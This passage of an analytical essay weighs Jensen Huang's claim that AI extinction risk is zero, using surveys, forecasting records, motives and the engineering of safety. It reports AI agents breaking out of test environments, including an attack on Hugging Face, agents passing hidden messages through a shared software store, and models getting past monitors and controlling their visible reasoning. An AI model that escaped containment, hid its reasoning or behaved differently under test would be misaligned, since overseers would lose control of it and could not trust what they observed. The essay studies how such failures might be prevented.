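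The division is less sharp than those labels suggest. In the survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. So at least 20% agreed with both.

Field also tested how well people knew the terms that safety researchers use. Of those surveyed, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or heard only the name. The better people knew the term, the less likely they were to say that the risks were overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them.

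The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. Field then gave everyone a short text to read, in most cases a warning about the dangers of technology, and their opinions barely changed. This result doesn't support the theory that ignorance causes scepticism, though a few minutes' reading is too little to rule it out.

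### Who chooses to answer

Specialists in AI safety know the arguments especially well, and their estimates are much higher. Before a private summit on existential risk in February 2026, the organisers asked the invited leaders and thinkers to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Of those who replied, 59 let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover every cause, including nuclear war.

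People rarely spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so many of the AI safety specialists were worried before they studied the subject. They could still be right, but their 25% can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried. Self-selection may also lower the estimates of ordinary AI researchers, because someone who became convinced that AI would kill everyone might leave the field and not appear in a survey of it.

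A lecture at Harvard University in March 2026 shows how strong self-selection can be. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them filled in a survey before and after the event. The survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), adapted the first AI Impacts question. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

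Some of that difference came from the wording. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and five of the seven ranges they offered were above 20%. But they also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same sentence as a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. About 40% of the undergraduates had agreed, compared with 93% of the audience. AI had advanced in between, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a talk with that title attracted people who were already concerned about the risk.

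The median rose to about 70% after the event. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers may have learned something or may have been easier to persuade. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
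|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of humanity dying in an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Delphi participants, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030, from the highest-rated risk | Mean 21.5% |
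| Leaders in AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI that companies develop largely unimpeded | Median about 50% before the talk, 70% after |

The AI Impacts survey has a milder version of the same problem, because 85% of the people it reached did not reply. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that people who answer are more likely to be junior or eager to express their views. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have had other priorities.

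Critics have also pointed to the survey's funder, Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on existential risk from AI. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to get a wider range of people. The funder's interests probably affect which questions AI Impacts asks more than how researchers answer them.

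Grace has a stronger case on the question of who replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people left in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people are unlikely to have taken part because they feared such machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, while the median for those who had thought about the subject a lot was 9%.

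This makes a huge bias unlikely, but a moderate one could still change the figures a lot. On each of the three extinction questions, at least 41% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If people with that view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about 19% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted.

Even if all of the nearly 15,700 researchers who did not reply thought the risk was exactly zero, more than 1,000 of their colleagues, about 6% of everyone contacted, still put it at 10% or higher. So AI researchers don't all agree that the idea is "complete nonsense", whatever the missing answers would have been. But the median for the whole group would be 0% if the missing researchers all thought the risk was zero, and about 50% if they were all as worried as the Harvard audience. Both figures are very unlikely, but the replies alone can't rule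 them out.

Grace makes only modest claims for the survey. She says it shows that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which others used to deny. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

Even if everyone had replied, their median would not be a measurement of the risk. The median of many guesses can be accurate. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected almost 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair, and their median was within 1% of the truth. But the guessers could see the ox, many had experience of cattle, and their mistakes went in both directions. AI researchers have never seen an AI catastrophe or learned from the results of earlier guesses about one. They have also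 read many of the same arguments, and if those arguments share a mistake, asking more researchers will not remove it.

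## Checking the records and interests of the people making predictions

Asking more AI researchers won't reveal any mistake they share, but checking their old forecasts might. Huang believes the people giving warnings have already failed that check. Scribner quotes him calling the doomers' record "literally horrible", and Huang told CBS that they must have "ulterior reasons".

### Hinton and the radiologists

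Huang gives a good example of a failed prediction. At a conference in Toronto in October 2016, Hinton compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

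Those ten years are over, and radiologists are doing well. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that they earned an average of $571,000 in the United States in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) puts the rise in demand for them at 26%. The Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* also describes rising workloads, but the radiologists' professional body set up that institute and benefits if people believe there is a shortage. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians around San Francisco. This is weaker evidence because technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results.

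*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton admits he was wrong about jobs. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton has a point about where the technology is heading. AI systems now find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some suggest a diagnosis. But he assumed that if a machine could read a scan, hospitals would not need the doctor. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) points out that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

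His advice could have done harm. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had closed their programmes in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in 2022. In a 2018 survey of Canadian medical students, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have put radiology first said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. That supports Huang's seventh claim, that the warnings do harm, at least when a warning comes with confident career advice.

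Hinton's error is also relevant to the part of the extinction argument about gradual disempowerment, which requires companies and governments to hand whole jobs to AI. He badly overestimated how quickly hospitals would do that. His error is much less relevant to whether a capable agent could escape its developers, since escaping would not depend on hospitals adopting it.

### Other misses

One bad forecast isn't enough to judge a forecaster's record. By mid-August, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions and marked four as missed. Those four came from Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all warned about AI, and each predicted faster progress than occurred. But five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" ones. Amodei's miss was also fairly close. He said in March 2025 that AI would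 be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Claude passed that level at Anthropic about a year after his deadline, though not necessarily elsewhere.

One of Yudkowsky's early forecasts is a more damaging example for the doomers. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel drew attention to this in 2022, arguing that people defer to Yudkowsky too much. The forecast was about a different technology, which never arrived, but its structure was very similar to that of his present warning.

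### The 2022 tournament

Huang could not show that worried people forecast worse than anyone else just by listing their failed predictions. Worried and unworried people would have to answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. They made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for reasons that helped others forecast better.

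Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. This table gives the median forecasts on AI, from an account that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar:

| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
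| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, which is about as close to Huang's 0% as a sensible forecast can get. This supports his number better than anything he has said in interviews. The AI experts put the chance at one in 5,000, twice the level suggested earlier as "too small to matter". The two groups' estimates differed 200-fold for 2030 but only about eightfold for 2100.

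However, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they expected AI to advance slowly. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that cheap AI able to replace all human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So faster progress should have raised the superforecasters' estimates several times over, but not to anywhere near Hinton's 10%. They also thought that such AI would be less dangerous than he does.

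Neither side changed its view much, despite having months to persuade the other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that agrees with them when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

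That would be a reasonable version of Huang's complaint. But someone who expects danger from systems not yet built would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later, so the pattern does not show which explanation is right.

The participants who best predicted other people's answers were less worried. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (five people) had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for the whole group. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts.

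Although the superforecasters' estimates were low, they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks.

### How the two groups scored

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

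| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Under the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier, the superforecasters' average penalty on these four questions is 2.6 and the experts' is 1.6. The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. This counts against Huang's third claim, because the experts gave AI a higher chance of killing everyone and also had the better record on how fast it would improve.

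The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Experts apparently expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

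Across all the questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts were on their own subjects. Individually, neither group's members beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The institute also found that the correlations between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk were close to zero. On this evidence, the doomers' record isn't horrible, but it gives no reason to trust them about extinction.

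### Forecasts made since 2025

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, reviewed the previous 18 months of AI forecasts. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public did worst, because they expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

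His own forecasts have also failed. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also quotes AI Impacts' follow-up survey from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

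Todd has an interest in this result too. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, and he is partly judging his own work. An 18-month period in which AI sped up will also make anyone who expected fast progress look good, just as the years after 2016 made people who doubted Hinton look good. But the test scores are public, and the errors are so large that a generous interpretation is hard to justify.

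Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Since 2022, people have tended to underestimate what AI can do, while the boldest predictions about its effects on society have mostly come true late or not at all. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes much longer than invention.

The most detailed doomer forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team that included Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this figure to about 75% in July. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one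 earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

That is a decent record for such an aggressive forecast, though again the forecasters graded themselves. It also slightly helps Huang's case, because if everything in the scenario happened at 75% of the predicted speed, the deaths it puts in mid-2030 would come in about spring 2032, after his deadline. Nobody knows whether the later, stranger parts would be delayed to the same degree, or happen at all.

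### Huang's own forecasts

Huang has also made forecasts about AI with deadlines. In January 2017 he announced that Nvidia and Audi would put a highly automated car on the road by 2020. Audi did not sell one, and in 2020 it gave up a much less ambitious system for traffic jams. In October 2017 he told reporters in Taipei that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so that forecast came true if a few cars in one place are enough.

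His most important forecast, made at Stanford University in March 2024, was that within five years AI would do well on every test people could think of. That deadline is 2029, and the mathematics results suggest that he may have been too cautious. He was too cautious about quantum computers in January 2025, when he said that very useful ones were probably 20 years away. Two months later, he did more than most forecasters do and invited the heads of quantum companies on stage to explain why he was wrong.

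Huang's forecasting record is mixed but fairly good, though none of these forecasts was about danger. The Stanford forecast also makes his 0% harder to defend. He expects AI to be very capable by 2030, so he can't justify a tiny chance of catastrophe by then on the grounds that AI will still be weak. Almost all of his confidence has to come from expecting engineers to keep it under control.

### What a record can show about extinction

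A forecaster's record is informative when the old questions resemble the new one. A meteorologist who has predicted rain on 1,000 days has faced nearly the same problem each time. Predicting how hospitals will staff their radiology departments requires knowledge of insurance, law and medical training, most of which doesn't help in predicting whether an AI agent would resist its developers.

Suppose that good judges of extinction risk get 60% of questions about jobs right, and poor judges get 50%. A reader who thought Hinton was equally likely to be either would lower the chance that he is a good judge from 50% to 44% after one miss. A long series of misses would matter more, but only if people who are better at predicting jobs are also better at judging extinction risk, and there was no sign of that in the tournament.

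Humanity's survival refutes a warning of extinction only if the warning's date has passed or its condition has been met. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast had a date, which passed without the forecast coming true. His present warning is about superhuman AI, so ten years of surviving weaker systems cannot refute it.

People can abuse this protection by always saying that the danger lies in the next system. Warnings deserve more credit when they include a specific ability and a date. Cotra's forecast about agents that secretly keep themselves running includes both, and she should lower her estimate if it has not come true by March 2027.

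### What Nvidia gains

Huang's charge of ulterior motives raises the question of whether he has them too. Most of his fortune is in Nvidia shares. Nvidia earned 88% of its revenue from data centres in the year to January 2025, mostly by selling chips for AI. As Hong notes, Nvidia's market value has risen with demand for AI, and a slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes could reduce that demand.

Exports give him a second reason to play down the danger. A stronger belief that AI could threaten humanity would strengthen the case for controlling chips as governments control materials for weapons. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025 after the United States began to require licences for a chip it had designed for China, and Huang called the export controls a failure. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump urged Nvidia in November to continue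 an internal investigation into whether it had complied with the controls. Trump was welcoming Huang back as chief executive, a little over a week after Huang had resigned amid reports about his private life, though those reports have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Some of Huang's safety proposals would also benefit Nvidia. He wants labs to use perhaps ten times as much computing power for evaluation, and they would buy much of it from Nvidia. He has accused others of stirring up alarm about AI and cybersecurity to create demand, yet Hong notes that Nvidia has itself moved into preventing break-ins by AI agents. The proposals may still be good, since a company can profit from a safety measure that is needed. But if Huang treats commercial benefit as proof of bad faith in others, he has to apply the same standard to Nvidia.

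### What the labs gain and lose

The labs have motives too. Rules that require expensive testing would be easier for OpenAI or Anthropic to follow than for a small rival or a group that gives its models away. Warnings that a system could threaten humanity can also work as advertising, because they make it sound powerful enough to transform a business. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and got a lot of publicity. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

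The warnings don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic's sale of shares on 19 November 2026 was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

But warnings also create problems for the labs that issue them. They give politicians a reason to restrict the labs, staff a reason to leave, and plaintiffs evidence that a company knew about a danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control. Airlines and drug companies don't promote their products by emphasizing the dangers, and a lab that only wanted to look impressive could likewise talk about curing diseases without mentioning extinction.

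Huang's account of the labs' motives is so flexible that it would fit almost anything they did. He has accused them of wanting new regulations that favour them, and also of wanting relief from existing laws. A company could want both, such as new standards together with an exemption from competition law. But Altman had an obvious commercial reason when he argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, and another when he began to say that worry was warranted. If having a commercial reason showed that he was insincere, he would count as insincere whatever he said.

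### The statement on Anthropic

Others share Huang's suspicion. On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

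The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers a "rare coalition", and they disagree about nearly everything else. Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, signed alongside Pinker, who does not. Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' questions because he found them slanted towards doom, also signed. Among the signers, Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, picks out Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. We can therefore infer from a signature what someone thinks of Anthropic, but very little about how likely they think extinction is.

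Some signers also had interests of their own. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes free models that compete with Anthropic's, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which also competes with Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks has advised xAI, and he runs the Center for AI Safety, which depends on donors who take the danger from AI seriously.

Even if every accusation in the statement is true, the statement supports only Huang's sixth claim. Anthropic may be using a real danger to sell shares, or making the danger worse while describing it accurately. Many of the signers object to the company for that reason, and they would reject the use of their statement as evidence that the danger is "complete nonsense".

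### People with less to gain

Commercial motives cannot explain all the warnings, because some are older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who devised the logarithmic scoring rule, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

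Others who warn about the risk have given up jobs or risked money. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic shortly before its record share sale. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. People do not usually give up that much for a claim they think is false. They may still be mistaken, and a warning can bring fame, a book contract or a post at a safety organisation.

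Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptics, but they are academics with little to gain, and their case is more careful than Huang's. LeCun's interests are more like Huang's, since he left Meta to start a company based on an alternative to language models and would benefit if investors agreed that language models were a dead end. A reader who ignored Huang completely because of his shares would still have to answer the arguments of the other three.

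### What a motive does to an argument

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy, but motives do matter when someone asks to be believed on trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and an independent expert says it is safe. If the expert would say this 90% of the time were AI safe and 30% of the time were it dangerous, the reader's estimate should fall to 3.6%. Now suppose the reassurance comes instead from a chip seller, who would give it 95% of the time if AI were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. The estimate should fall only from 10% to 9.5%, because the seller would probably have said the same thing even if AI were dangerous.

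The same calculation applies to warnings. If a charity depends on fearful donors and would warn people almost regardless of the facts, its warning should raise the 10% estimate to only about 10.5%.

In both cases, the speaker's motive removes most of the reason to change your estimate when you hear the claim, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before anyone spoke. The motive also doesn't affect an argument whose steps the reader can check. RAND's point that the world has too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone is just as sound when a chip seller repeats it, and the boat-racing program did drive in circles, even if the person telling the story is trying to sell a book.

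Huang's 0% and Hinton's 10% are mostly testimony, because neither man has shown how he got his number. Huang's claim about engineering is an argument, and testing it means checking how well containment and verification work.

Statements against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight. One example is OpenAI's admission that its training reinforced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. Another is Huang's willingness to shut down labs that cannot contain their experiments, since those labs are among his biggest customers.

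## Testing the claim that safety is an engineering problem

A reader could accept all of Huang's proposals for making AI safe and still reject his 0% estimate of extinction risk. He wants labs to contain their agents, limit the methods those agents may use, do far more checking, accept outside audits and hold back any product that isn't ready. He relies on existing liability law to deal with companies that fail to do these things.

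According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), Huang told Klein that the labs don't already work like this because they spent more than ten years trying to make AI useful at all and put nearly everything into capability. He said they are only now turning from research laboratories into companies that engineer products. On this view, the incidents of 2026 are the faults of a young industry, and better engineering will fix them.

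Many people who fear extinction would welcome most of this programme, but they disagree with Huang about whether it is enough. To justify a figure of 0%, the programme would have to work at every lab until the end of 2030, on systems much more capable than today's.

### Reversing the 80/20 split

Suppose a lab divides its effort as Huang says most do, with 80 units on capability and 20 on checking. It could move towards Nvidia's reverse split in several ways:

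| Change | Capability | Checking | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Reverse the split within the same budget | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Do ten times as much checking | 80 | 200 | 71% |
| Do 16 times as much checking | 80 | 320 | 80% |

Reversing the split within the same budget would cut capability work by three-quarters, which would amount to a drastic slowdown. The tenfold increase, which is Huang's guess for the computing power that labs might use for evaluation, would achieve most of that reversal without cutting capability work, but it would nearly triple the lab's total spending.

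More testing also gives agents more chances to escape. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of the runs that might have had internet access. At that rate, break-ins would rise in proportion to the number of runs, so labs need better containment before they do much more testing.

### Nvidia's containment platform

Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. One part, OpenShell, runs an agent in an isolated environment and controls which files, tools, networks and passwords it can reach. Nvidia says OpenShell denies access by default and grants only the permissions the agent's declared task requires. It enforces these rules outside the agent's process, so nothing the model writes can change them.

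The other part, Sentry, runs on a separate chip. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, says it can quarantine a suspicious agent "in milliseconds". OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so Sentry would be a great improvement if it flagged the right agents.

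*Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Boitano said the platform could, "from what we know", have prevented that attack if labs had been using it early on to evaluate their models. This is plausible, because OpenAI had left out several safeguards and a system that denies access by default would have closed some of the gaps. But it is a judgement about a past event, and a better test would be to give the same models the same impossible tasks inside the platform and count how many get out.

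Agents also need some access to be useful. An agent that writes software usually has to download other software, and OpenAI's agents used a shared store of such software to pass messages to one another. The more a company wants an agent to do, the more permissions it has to grant, and any of them could give the agent a way to escape its restrictions.

People can also make mistakes when setting up the platform. In Anthropic's four cases, an outside partner had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet. OpenShell could have prevented this only if the partner had installed it and given it the right rules.

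It is also unclear how widely the leading labs will use it. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* lists Microsoft and SpaceX among the 36 companies that joined an earlier Nvidia safety initiative, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Anthropic has since joined the new platform as one of dozens of partners. When reporters asked whether OpenAI or Anthropic would use it to monitor their training runs, Boitano referred them to the companies.

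### Why a model is harder to check than a chip

Chip designers start from a written specification of what the chip must do. Before a factory makes the chip, they simulate the design, compare its results with the specification, and sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit always gives the right answer. These methods can miss errors. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. But everyone could agree that the chip was faulty, because division has a right answer.

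A chip can also meet its specification and still be unsafe. In January 2018 researchers revealed a weakness called Spectre that affected almost all modern processors. To save time, these processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. They discard wrong guesses, so their final answers are correct, but the guesses leave traces that an attacker can use to work out secrets such as passwords. Designers had specified only the answers, and they overlooked the traces for about two decades.

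No one has a specification for a model's goals that a computer could check. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should act and why, but it is in ordinary language and leaves a lot to judgement. To check even a simple rule such as "never cause serious harm", a computer would need an exact definition of harm and a reliable way to predict each action's consequences.

Telling agents which methods are off limits has the same problem, because nobody can list every bad method in advance. A list would not have been enough in 2026 anyway, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could identify the rule they were breaking, but their training had not made them follow it.

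Huang came close to accepting this difference in the Klein interview. Dellinger (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*, quotes him imagining engineers who cannot make a robotaxi handle a difficult situation because "these cars are not programmed, they're trained". He said they should not ship the car. That is sensible, but they can hold it back only if they know the problem exists. Chip designers can find such problems by comparing the chip with its specification, whereas an AI lab has to rely on tests and judgement.

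Verification is powerful where engineers can say exactly what they want, and AI has greatly reduced the human work it requires. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, it first had to fix bugs it had found. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system.

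Unlike a test, which tries only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers every input within its scope. One of Claude's proofs covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that they cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run only one sequence of instructions at a time. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only memory errors. An agent could still use a library with no memory errors to break into a hospital's computers.

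Such proofs are more useful for containment than for alignment. "This agent cannot connect to any computer outside this list" is a precise statement about ordinary software, so engineers could try to prove it without knowing anything about the agent's goals. Huang's comparison with chips therefore works much better for containment than for alignment. But a proof about software usually assumes that the hardware works as described, and Spectre showed that it may not.

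### How cars became safer

Huang also compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. The American figures partly support him. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By 1966, when Congress authorized federal safety standards for cars, the rate was 5.5, and by 2023 it was about 1.3. It fell by roughly three-quarters both before and after federal regulation began.

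Seat belts took both engineering and law, and the engineering was finished long before most people benefited from it. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point belt in 1959, and federal rules required belts in new American cars from 1968. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. States then began requiring people to wear them, and about nine in ten now do.

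Car makers and regulators could also learn from accidents. About 50,000 Americans died on the roads in 1966, but after each crash there were still people to examine the wreckage. The AI incidents of 2026 were also recoverable, and labs have tightened their tests because of them. But nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone or made people permanently lose control.

Testing can rarely show that a serious failure is uncommon enough. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night. An AI lab would need about three million test runs without a break-in to be 95% confident that break-ins occurred in fewer than one in a million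 runs. It might have to start again with each new model.

This calculation assumes that a product behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. American researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on real journeys, and labs likewise have to monitor models in real use.

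### Monitoring models

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, often another AI model, can search it for harmful plans. This method is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

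The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated containment. Recent models got past a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier models did. This is evidence that models can do this when told to, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to. Still, Huang's safeguards have to work on the models of 2030, and the institute concluded that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning.

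Researchers can also look inside the model. A full explanation of how it works would be the closest equivalent to inspecting a chip's circuits. Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such an explanation had proved difficult. The team is now concentrating on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success at translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. The team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

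Huang could fairly call this an engineering problem that engineers are making progress on. But that doesn't mean they will solve it by a particular date, or before someone builds a system that makes it urgent.

Even an accurate monitor can be hard to use, because most agents behave well. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day, and one in 23,500, or about 43 in total, attempts a break-in. A monitor that catches 99% of these attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless runs will raise about 42 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. It will also miss an attempt every two or three days. Staff who find that 24 out of 25 alarms are false may stop taking them seriously or make the monitor less sensitive.

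### Harm before a product ships

"Don't ship the product" is advice about when to give a system to customers, but OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July it expected such incidents to become more common as more models acquired hacking skills.

Klein raised this objection. According to 冷眸, Huang answered that the lab should find the root cause, fix it and improve its procedures. He would shut a lab down only if it said that it had no way to contain its experiments. This is reasonable, but it requires a different rule from "don't ship". The lab needs to know when it is safe to start an experiment, and it has to decide before it has the results.

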